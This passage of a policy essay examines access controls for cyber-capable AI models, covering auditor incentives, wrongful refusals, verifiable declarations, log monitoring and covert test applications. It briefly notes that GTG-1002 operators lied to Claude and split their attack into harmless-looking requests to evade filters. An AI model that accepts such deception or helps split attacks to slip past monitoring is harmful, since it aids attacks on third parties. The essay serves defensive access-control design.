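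Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems. It told CBS News that it had not detected any breach beyond the vendor's environment or any compromise of its own systems. Anthropic did not fully confirm Bloomberg's account. VKTR reported that the company had not confirmed how the group got in, whether the group still had access, or whether the group had used the model's offensive capabilities.

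If Bloomberg's account is right, stricter questions for Project Glasswing's members would not have stopped the group, which never applied to join. The contractor apparently had a legitimate reason to be near the model but no permission to share it. A provider therefore has to apply the same access limits to its own staff and vendors as to its customers, with credentials that work only for a named person, from approved devices and for the models the job requires.

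## Resisting pressure to approve, and limiting wrongful refusals

Even with a good check, somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose a testing firm supplies a reference letter from a client, and the client doesn't answer the phone. The reviewer can keep calling, refuse the firm, or accept the letter without confirmation. She has a reason to accept it if her bonus depends on sales, or if the firm could take the same letter to a less demanding rival provider.

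Competition makes this worse because an applicant needs only one lenient reseller. If five resellers could approve access to the same model, and each had an independent 80% chance of stopping a particular impostor, an impostor who tried all five would have about a 67% chance of getting past at least one. Resellers that became known for asking few questions would also attract more customers, including honest ones.

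### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories. For a randomly chosen half, they changed four things:

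1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace him.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

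Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. Most of the reported readings fell just below the limit. When the colleges measured particulates at the same plants, 59% of their readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more violations at the plants where they were independent. This suggests that incentives mattered more than character. The plants also polluted less, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

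Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure what each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay change helped. They also warned that the benefits might fade after two years, for example if the people repeating the measurements began colluding with the auditors. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and required someone to double-check auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The experimenters belong to J-PAL, a research network.

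An AI provider could look for similar clustering in its approvals. If nearly all the small testing firms one reviewer approved were 13 months old with exactly two certified testers, at or just above Anthropic's minimums, a colleague should reopen some of the files. Many small firms will honestly fall just above the minimums, so the pattern alone would not justify an accusation.

### Mortgage brokers and unverified incomes

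*Liar's Loan?* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014) studied 721,767 mortgages that a large American bank issued between January 2004 and February 2008. About 70% were low-documentation loans, for which the bank did not fully verify borrowers' statements about their finances. The bank arranged some loans itself. Others came through correspondents (brokers with a long-term and often exclusive relationship with the bank) or through independent brokers, whose income came mainly from the volume of loans they arranged.

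The table shows the share of loans on which borrowers fell at least 60 days behind or lost their homes.

| Who arranged the loan | Full documentation | Low documentation |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | 13.2% | 18.0% |
| A correspondent | 18.9% | 29.3% |
| An independent broker | 24.6% | 33.1% |

About three-quarters of the gap between the bank's own loans and the independent brokers' came from differences the bank could see, such as lower credit scores. The brokers brought in riskier customers, and the bank accepted them. But almost none of the gap between full- and low-documentation loans came from anything in the bank's records, where low-documentation borrowers looked just as good as the others.

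Jiang and colleagues estimated that low-documentation borrowers, excluding the self-employed, overstated their incomes by 28.7% on average, based on a comparison with similar borrowers whose incomes the bank had verified. People with higher incomes are normally less likely to miss payments, but among low-documentation borrowers who used independent brokers, those who claimed higher incomes were more likely to miss payments, other things being equal. A gatekeeper that gives more access to people who make bigger unverified claims could likewise favour those who exaggerate most.

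The bank sold more than 85% of its loans to investors, which weakened its reason to be careful. An AI provider is in a similar position when strangers bear most of the harm from a bad approval.

This study provides weaker evidence about incentives than the Gujarat experiment, because borrowers chose their brokers and their type of loan. Bocian and Ernst, commenting on an earlier draft, urged the researchers to control for house prices in each metropolitan area. The published version controls for them only by state.

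*Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2013) tested the effect of pay more directly, through a field experiment in which a large bank moved some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. Those officers made loans 31% more often, the loans were 15% larger, and the likelihood of default rose by 28%. The officers were bank employees, so a provider can't solve the problem just by taking approvals away from outsiders.

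### What carries over to AI access

| Safeguard | At an AI provider | At a cloud platform or reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants cannot choose their checker | Assign applications to reviewers at random | Send every application to the provider |
| Pay does not depend on approval | Give reviewers no sales targets | Pay the same fee for handling an application, whatever the outcome |
| Someone else repeats a random sample of checks | Have a separate team gather fresh evidence | Let the provider contact applicants directly |
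| Accuracy affects pay | Count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals | Reduce fees for forwarding false or incomplete evidence |

Anthropic already decides on access applications itself instead of leaving them to resellers. Customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft apply in Anthropic's portal, as do customers of coding tools built on Claude. Specialized Access, the top tier, is not available through those tools. A reseller may still help a customer prepare misleading answers, but it can't approve the application.

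OpenAI's arrangement for companies is harder to judge. If a company can't see the access it expects, OpenAI tells it to ask its account team to confirm that it has been approved. Account teams at software companies often have sales responsibilities too, and OpenAI's instructions don't specify whether these teams influence approvals or are kept separate from them.

Two differences from Gujarat limit how much these safeguards can do. Repeat checks work only for claims about facts, because nobody can measure an applicant's purpose the way the colleges could remeasure a factory's smoke. Gujarat also had a regulator with power over every auditor, but an AI provider writes its own rules, sells the access and judges the applicants, and an applicant it refuses can try a competitor. Common minimum standards would help with that, but a shared list of refused applicants would spread one provider's mistakes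 to the others.

### Approved users who lost access

A provider that responds to these pressures by checking more strictly will turn away more honest people. In the earlier worked example, these people's losses were the largest drawback of checking. OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows how hard it can be for individuals to recover from a provider's mistake.

On 19 August, users wrote on OpenAI's community forum that they had lost access to Daybreak Blue, the defensive tier. OpenAI said it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It called this "our error", apologised and invited the affected users to apply again. It would judge new applications under its current requirements and did not guarantee approval. At the time, OpenAI did not allow retries or appeals after a failed verification, and its support staff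 could neither change a result nor explain it.

OpenAI did not publish the number of people affected or explain how the fault worked. The fault might have let through people who had not passed the check, or it might have damaged the records of people who had. OpenAI's statement is consistent with either, so it is not evidence that unqualified people had access.

Several users said their reapplications failed. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a forum thread, one wrote that he lost access after using the tier for more than a month, followed OpenAI's instructions, and was then told that his identity couldn't be verified or his account was ineligible. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, another reported that he was rejected three times and then could no longer start the process. These are unconfirmed anecdotes, and people who regained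 access easily had little reason to post, so the posts can't show how many of the affected users qualified or how often reapplying worked.

In a third thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user asked OpenAI only to confirm that the "failed" result in its records matched the result from Persona, the company that checks IDs. He said support staff repeatedly replied that they could not override results or disclose reasons. OpenAI could have answered his question without telling an impostor anything about how it detects forgeries.

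### People whom strict checks exclude

Some honest people can't pass a check however carefully the gatekeeper applies it. A freelancer has no employer to vouch for her. A refugee may have no passport that the software accepts. A self-taught researcher may have found serious flaws without paying for a certificate. Account security rules can exclude people too. The user who opened the third thread wrote that his work email address was not eligible for the login setting OpenAI required, so he created a personal account and then failed verification on it.

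A researcher in an unsupported region can't get access by submitting better documents, because the restriction doesn't depend on her honesty. Providers may have legal or security reasons for such limits, but they should tell her that her region is unsupported before she uploads her passport, since collecting it would put her privacy at risk without helping her get access.

Others qualify but don't want to give a company a scan of their face. They can't change their face if the scan is stolen, as they could change a password. A stolen passport image could also help someone impersonate them elsewhere. Researchers who investigate governments or criminal groups may have particular reason to fear a database that links their legal names to their work. Deleting the images soon after the check would reduce the danger but make disputed decisions harder to review.

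### Whether open-weight models make gates pointless

Attackers can avoid application forms by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider's permission or monitoring. If such a model were as good at attacks as the restricted model, strict checks would burden honest users without denying attackers much.

The strength of this objection depends on how far open models lag in cyber ability. Rankings of general ability may misstate that lag, because a model can be good at writing software and poor at carrying out a long attack. A provider could instead measure the lag by running the best open model on the benchmark it uses for its own tiers. If the open model completed 30% of the challenges, and the provider's own models first reached 30% seven months earlier, the lag on that benchmark would be about seven months. The provider should also let testers adapt the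 open model for attacks, as real attackers could.

Even a delay of months can help, because defenders can use the time to fix flaws. Suppose a software company with early access fixes a tenth of its remaining serious flaws each month. After six months it would have fixed about 47% of them, compared with 19% after two. The real benefit would be smaller, since customers are often slow to install patches and new code brings new flaws. Defenders gain nothing from the delay if they are refused access too, so wrongful refusals weaken the main reply to the objection.

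Attackers seem to have found hosted models worth some trouble. The GTG-1002 operators lied to Claude, and other groups stole customers' keys, when they could have downloaded a different model. Claude may just have been more convenient, but using it gave Anthropic a chance to catch them.

These arguments support temporary access restrictions. Once an open model matches the capabilities in a tier, the provider should drop most of the paperwork for that tier but keep the monitoring. It can then reserve its strictest checks for capabilities that attackers can't yet get from a downloadable model.

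### Making refusals fairer

Published criteria let people see whether they qualify before they hand over personal documents. Providers can state which facts an applicant must prove and still keep their methods for detecting forgeries secret. They should also accept more than one kind of proof for each fact, as Anthropic does when it lets testing firms show either accreditation or a vulnerability they were credited with finding.

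| Usual proof | Who may lack it | Possible alternative | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport and selfie | People without an accepted document, or unwilling to have their face scanned | A notary or bank confirms identity in person | The notary or bank may make mistakes |
| Business registration | Freelancers and new firms | A reviewer calls two past clients on numbers she finds herself | Clients could collude |
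| Professional certificate | Self-taught researchers | Credited vulnerability reports | Skill does not show good intent |
| Company email address | Volunteers who maintain free software | The applicant publishes a code in the project's official repository | An intruder could have stolen access to it |
| Hardware key | People who can't afford or easily buy one | The provider lends a key | The user could pass it on |

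Alternative routes take more staff time, and impostors will look for the weakest one. A provider should therefore track how often each route leads to misuse and tighten the ones that often do, instead of closing them all in advance.

When a provider refuses an applicant, it should name the claim it could not confirm. "We could not reach your client" gives an honest tester something to fix. It also helps an impostor a little, but far less than explaining how the reviewer spotted an altered document would. Sometimes the provider can offer a lower tier instead of refusing outright. Anthropic asks for a single application and places the applicant in the highest tier that the information supports.

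Someone who did not make the original decision should hear appeals and be able to change it. Each appeal should start by checking whether the provider recorded the result correctly. If the provider caused the problem, it should be responsible for fixing it, for example by reviewing the original evidence before asking users to start again. Meanwhile, it could let them keep limited access unless it has specific reasons to suspect them. Publishing how many appeals succeed would help outsiders judge the original decisions, though the figure would leave out honest people who gave up.

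Sales staff can help a customer gather documents, but they should not choose the reviewer, set her pay or overrule her. The provider should record any contact between sales staff and the reviewer about an application. It can also compare approval rates for large and small customers who supplied similar evidence. If large customers pass more often, someone outside the sales department should find out why.

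## Making the remaining declarations count and testing the gate

Even after checking everything it can, a provider still relies on a testing firm's word for the firm's purpose, its future conduct and, often, its clients' permission. But the provider can word the firm's declarations so that later events could prove them false, and then look for those events. "We carry out authorised security testing" is almost useless for this, because a firm that attacks the wrong server can say it thought it had permission.

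### A declaration that later conduct can contradict

Suppose a firm has a two-week job testing an online shop. The provider could ask it to sign these six statements:

1. We will use this access only on the systems listed in our schedule, and only between the dates shown there.
2. Before we test a system, we will get its owner's written agreement to the test and to our methods. We will keep the agreement for two years and show it to the provider within two working days of a request.
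3. Our purpose is to find flaws, confirm that an attacker could exploit them, and report them to the owner. We will not give or sell a flaw or an exploit to anyone else without the owner's written consent.
4. Only the employees named in the schedule will use this access.
5. We will update the schedule before we test a new system or add an employee. If we test anything outside it, we will stop and tell the provider within 24 hours.
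6. Our technical director, named below, has compared the schedule with our contracts. We understand that the provider may end our access and claim damages if we knowingly make a false statement here.

The schedule for this job lists the network addresses of the shop's website and customer database, the dates 1 to 14 March, and two testers. On 20 March, one of the testers asks the model to break into the shop's payroll server. Software can detect that the server isn't on the schedule and that the end date has passed, so a reviewer asks for the owner's agreement. If the shop extended the job and the firm forgot to update the schedule, the firm can produce the new agreement. If it can't, the provider has good grounds to end the firm's access without proving what anyone intended.

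| Promise | What the provider can compare it with | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Listed systems and dates | Targets and times in the logs | A forbidden target disguised as a listed one |
| The owner's agreement | The document, and a call to the owner | A forged agreement, if nobody calls |
| Reporting flaws to the owner | The owner's confirmation that a report arrived | A copy sold in secret |
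| Named employees | Login records | A colleague using the tester's computer |
| Updating the schedule | Dated versions of the schedule | Tests the firm ran with another tool |

Specific wording may also make some people more honest, as it did in the tax experiment, but it is useful here mainly because the provider can check a specific declaration. Collecting these details also creates a risk, because a list of companies under test would be valuable to a thief. The provider should store network addresses without client names where it can, and delete them when it no longer needs them. Bug bounty hunters often can't list their targets in advance, but they could name the bounty scheme whose rules they will follow.

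Existing programmes do some of this. Anthropic does not let applicants edit an application after submitting it, but they can download a copy, so both sides have a fixed record. It asks firms that do client work to describe their service, but does not list the clients' systems among the things to prepare. Applicants to OpenAI's Daybreak must be willing to answer further questions both before and after they get access.

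### Officers, reviews and expiry dates

Having a named officer sign the declaration makes it harder for a firm to blame a false answer on a junior employee. The officer should have enough authority to stop a test and should have to confirm a specific check, such as comparing the schedule with the contracts. Otherwise, she may sign the declaration without reading it.

The provider also has to link activity to the people who made the promises. OpenAI's August 2026 enterprise terms made the customer responsible for everything done with its approved user accounts and API keys. The terms barred the customer from sharing or selling that access without written consent and required it to report suspected unauthorised use immediately.

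Automatic filters can search the resulting logs for misuse, but people should review what the filters flag before the provider ends anyone's access. Suppose 20 of 5,000 approved accounts are misusing a model, and a filter flags 90% of those and 2% of the others. It would flag 18 misusers and about 100 honest users, so closing every flagged account would mostly punish the honest ones.

Random audits can catch misuse that the filters miss. An auditor could pick 50 firms a year, including ones with no flags, choose one past test from each firm's logs, ask the firm for the agreement from the tested system's owner, and call the owner to confirm it. In the same audit, the auditor could check security attestations, for example by asking for proof that the firm checked its testers' backgrounds.

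Approvals also need end dates, because firms change owners and testers change jobs. Permission to test a system should expire when the client's agreement does, while a firm's general approval might last a year. Anthropic's programme rules include no fixed expiry date.

A provider that finds a problem can respond without closing the account. Anthropic can narrow a grant, and OpenAI's terms let it suspend access without a refund, demand more documents or add conditions. A provider could suspend access to one target within minutes and leave the decision about the whole account to a person. That would limit the harm from a real attack without stopping all of an honest firm's work over one mistaken flag.

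### Monitoring and zero data retention

Under a zero data retention agreement, a provider doesn't keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Security firms have good reason to want this, because their prompts may contain a client's source code, passwords and unpatched flaws, and anyone who stole the provider's logs would get these too.

Filters can still block a request as it arrives, but without stored records the provider can't easily connect many small requests that each look harmless. The GTG-1002 operators split their work into requests like these. Human reviewers also need records to read, and auditors need them to compare a declaration with the user's activity.

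Anthropic weakens its monitoring when it exempts customers from its retention rule. Exempt customers may use the programme only for internal work, but that limit is a promise about future conduct, and without retained data Anthropic has less evidence of whether they kept it.

Anthropic's planned alternative, storage in cloud systems that the customer controls, could protect clients' secrets better. It would help with enforcement only if the customer can't secretly delete or change the records and has to open them when a serious flag appears. Another compromise is to keep only the account, time, target address and type of activity for each request. That would be enough to detect the visit to the payroll server on 20 March, but not to show what the tester did there, and it would still reveal which companies were under test.

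### Penalties that nobody enforces

Americans who buy guns from licensed dealers sign a federal form certifying that they can legally do so. A buyer who lies can face a fine, prison or both. GAO's *Law Enforcement* (2018) examined what happened to buyers whom federal background checks stopped in fiscal year 2017.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Transactions checked | 8,606,286 |
| Purchases denied | 112,090 |
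| Denials referred to field offices for investigation | 12,710 |
| Prosecutions by June 2018 | 12 |

Prosecutors had therefore charged about one person for every 9,300 denials. By the earlier deterrence formula, a $50,000 penalty imposed at that rate averages about $5 per denied buyer. Some denied buyers may not have known that the law barred them, so the number of denials may overstate the number of liars. The checks also stopped the sales even when nobody prosecuted the buyer. AI providers have no such check for a false declaration of purpose, so weak enforcement matters more for them.

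The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which investigates these cases, had limited staff, and the number it referred to field offices each year had risen from about 5,200 in 2011. Federal officials told GAO that the prosecutions could take significant effort and might do less for public safety than other gun cases. Ten of the 13 states GAO selected did not investigate or prosecute denials either. But one state reported about 1,900 referrals for prosecution and 470 convictions in 2017, so enforcement was possible where officials gave it priority.

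Proving intent is another obstacle. The public radio station HPPR quoted Gretta Goodwin, a GAO director, as saying it is "extremely difficult to prove" that someone knowingly lied on the form. She added that repeated rejections make it easier. An AI provider can apply this by telling a firm in writing exactly which test went outside its declaration, so that the firm would find it hard to call a second violation a misunderstanding.

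GAO recommended that ATF assess its use of warning letters, which some field offices sent instead of seeking prosecution. ATF considered requiring every office to send them but decided that the costs outweighed the likely benefits. In 2019, ATF reported a new process for sharing details of denied buyers with state intelligence centres, which could decide whether to act.

### Fake buyers of radioactive materials

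A covert test application is a deliberately false application that an auditor authorises to check whether the gate stops it. GAO has several times used such applications to test the controls that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and individual states apply to radioactive materials.

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) describes a test, requested by a Senate subcommittee, in which GAO applied for licences for two invented companies. The NRC licensed one of them in about four weeks. An NRC examiner asked that company to certify that it would return its equipment to its office between jobs. It had no office, but the investigators sent the certification anyway, and the NRC approved the application four days after their final correction. NRC guidance listed 12 screening criteria, but examiners who saw no reason for suspicion didn't have to take the suggested steps. GAO withdrew the other company's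 application when state examiners said they would visit. Afterwards, the NRC suspended its licensing programme and issued new screening guidance.

GAO's 2016 *Nuclear Security*, a later report with the same main title, tested the improved process with three more invented companies. Officials visited the companies' empty premises, and the officials' questions stopped two of the applications. The third official accepted GAO's assurances without examining key parts of the business. That company got its licence, and sellers agreed to supply it. The NRC responded by training officials to be more sceptical on visits.

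The chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security requested the next test, which targeted sellers. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two American sellers accepted forged licences and shipped dangerous radioactive material. GAO's investigators refused the deliveries, so the material went back. The rules did not require the sellers to ask a regulator whether the licences were genuine.

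A foreign seller did ask, although no US rule required it to and it stood to lose a sale. The state regulator recognised the forgery and called the FBI. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* also reports two successful orders and one that failed because someone identified the licence as fraudulent.

The NRC drafted a rule that would make sellers verify these licences, but in March 2024 its commissioners announced that they could not reach a decision. GAO found that they had taken no further action by March 2026. The NRC had also postponed work on making licences harder to forge, and expected to finish it in early 2027. The 2007 test led to changes within weeks. But sellers still didn't have to make the phone call that had exposed the forgery almost four years after the most recent test.

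### Test orders for synthetic DNA

In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) tested 38 companies that make DNA to order by ordering DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus or to ricin, a toxin. They write that law enforcement was explicitly aware of the orders, while Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) describes the experiment as under FBI supervision.

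Thirty-six of the 38 providers shipped material, all of it legal to sell. Only one asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work, and only for part of what it shipped. The customer used a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology and the address of a nonprofit with no laboratory, either of which could have prompted a question. Several weeks after the researchers' law enforcement contacts were due to speak to the providers, the team placed new orders with eight of them. All eight shipped, and none checked the customer's identity.

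*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, called the study misleading because the companies knew that the orders were connected to prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The consortium said that its members had screened correctly. Some members told Edison and colleagues that they had recognised the sequences but shipped them because the sale was legal, and that asking for authorisation would lose them customers. The test therefore measured which orders got through, but in most cases it couldn't show whether a provider had missed the problem or decided not to ask for authorisation.

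Some operators of commercial screening systems said they would update them, but legal pressure seems to have achieved more. After France publicised its rules on some DNA fragments in 2024, providers serving French researchers increasingly adopted screening tools that they had earlier declined even for free. In the United States, a federal bill and a Californian one would make screening of orders and customers mandatory, according to The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

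The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) has planned a more systematic approach. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a programme for 2024 and 2025 that varies both the customers' attributes and the sequences' level of risk. EBRC consults providers, law enforcement and national security agencies on the design.

An AI provider could adopt a similar plan. Someone senior who does not run the approvals team should authorise the tests in writing, because an outsider who lied on OpenAI's enterprise form without permission would breach its terms. The auditors can use their real identities and lie only about their role, clients or purpose, which avoids forging government documents. If the provider admits them, they should record the result and never use the access. The provider should also interview the reviewers to learn whether they missed the warning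 signs or felt unable to act on them. Some of the secret applicants should be people who qualify, since a gate that refuses everyone would pass a test with only impostors.

### Five measures for an AI tier

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead | What Anthropic and OpenAI publish in their programme rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | Share of covert false applications admitted | Easy tests flatter the gate | No rate |
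| False refusal | Share of applications refused from people known to qualify | Leaves out people who never apply | No rate |
| Time to decision | Days from a complete application to an answer | An average hides the slowest cases | Targets from Anthropic, but no results |
| Misuse per admitted account | Confirmed misusers per 1,000 accounts in a year | Falls if the provider stops looking | No rate |
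| Time to withdrawal | Time from the first misuse to the loss of access | Leaves out misuse that nobody finds | No figures |

In July 2026, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* acknowledged that Anthropic expected to decline some eligible applications, but it gave no rate. In October, Anthropic's target for decisions was seven business days. By December, the target depended on the kind of application. For example, it was about a week for a managed service, while Specialized Access had no target.

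A provider should measure how long it takes to withdraw access by counting from the first misuse. If an attack starts on Monday, a filter flags it on Thursday and the provider closes the account on Friday, the attacker has had four days, but counting from the flag would give only one.

Targets should also come in pairs, because a provider can improve one measure at the expense of another. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* proposes that 90% of DNA providers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while legitimate customers can still order cheaply and easily. An AI provider could likewise aim to admit fewer than 5% of false applications while refusing fewer than 2% of qualified ones.

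### What 30 refusals can prove

Suppose auditors send 30 false applications and the provider admits none. The provider's true acceptance rate for false applications could still be about 10%, because at that rate the provider would reject all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰).

The usual 95% upper limit is the acceptance rate, p, at which 30 tests would produce no acceptances only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick approximation, which is 10% here.

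| False applications sent | Admitted | The true rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 14.9% |
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

A rate of 10% would be a serious weakness if refused applicants could keep reapplying, as Anthropic allows. With an independent 10% chance each time, someone who applied five times would have a 41% chance of getting in.

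The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real attacks. Thirty applications that name the same invented employer reveal little more than one would, and a criminal group may prepare better than an auditor. Auditors should therefore vary the false claims and report results separately for each kind of claim, though each kind then gets fewer tests.

Small tests are much better at showing that a gate can fail than at measuring how often it does. In GAO's 2022 investigation, two of three orders succeeded. One success was enough to show that a forged licence could work, but two in three is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

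The same arithmetic applies to audits of approved users. If a provider thoroughly examines a random sample of 300 of its 5,000 accounts and finds no misuse, up to about 1% of all accounts, or 50, could still be misusing the model.

### Warning signs between tests

Full tests take time, so a provider should also watch for signs of trouble in its daily records:

- Victims or journalists discover misuse before the provider does.
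- Nobody has lost access for a year. The users may all be honest, but perhaps nobody is reading the flags.
- The approval rate rises before sales deadlines, or differs sharply between reviewers who handle similar applications.
- Many applicants describe their work in almost the same words. They may have copied a legitimate guide, or one person may have written all the applications.
- Applicants who fail one check keep succeeding through another route.
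- Firms rarely update their schedules, although their logs contain new targets.
- More honest applicants abandon the process halfway, which can make the remaining pool more dangerous even if the checks themselves haven't changed.

Most of these signs have innocent explanations, so the provider should investigate a random sample of the affected accounts or applications. If it finds misuse, it can stop approving new users through that route until it has fixed the fault and retested the route.
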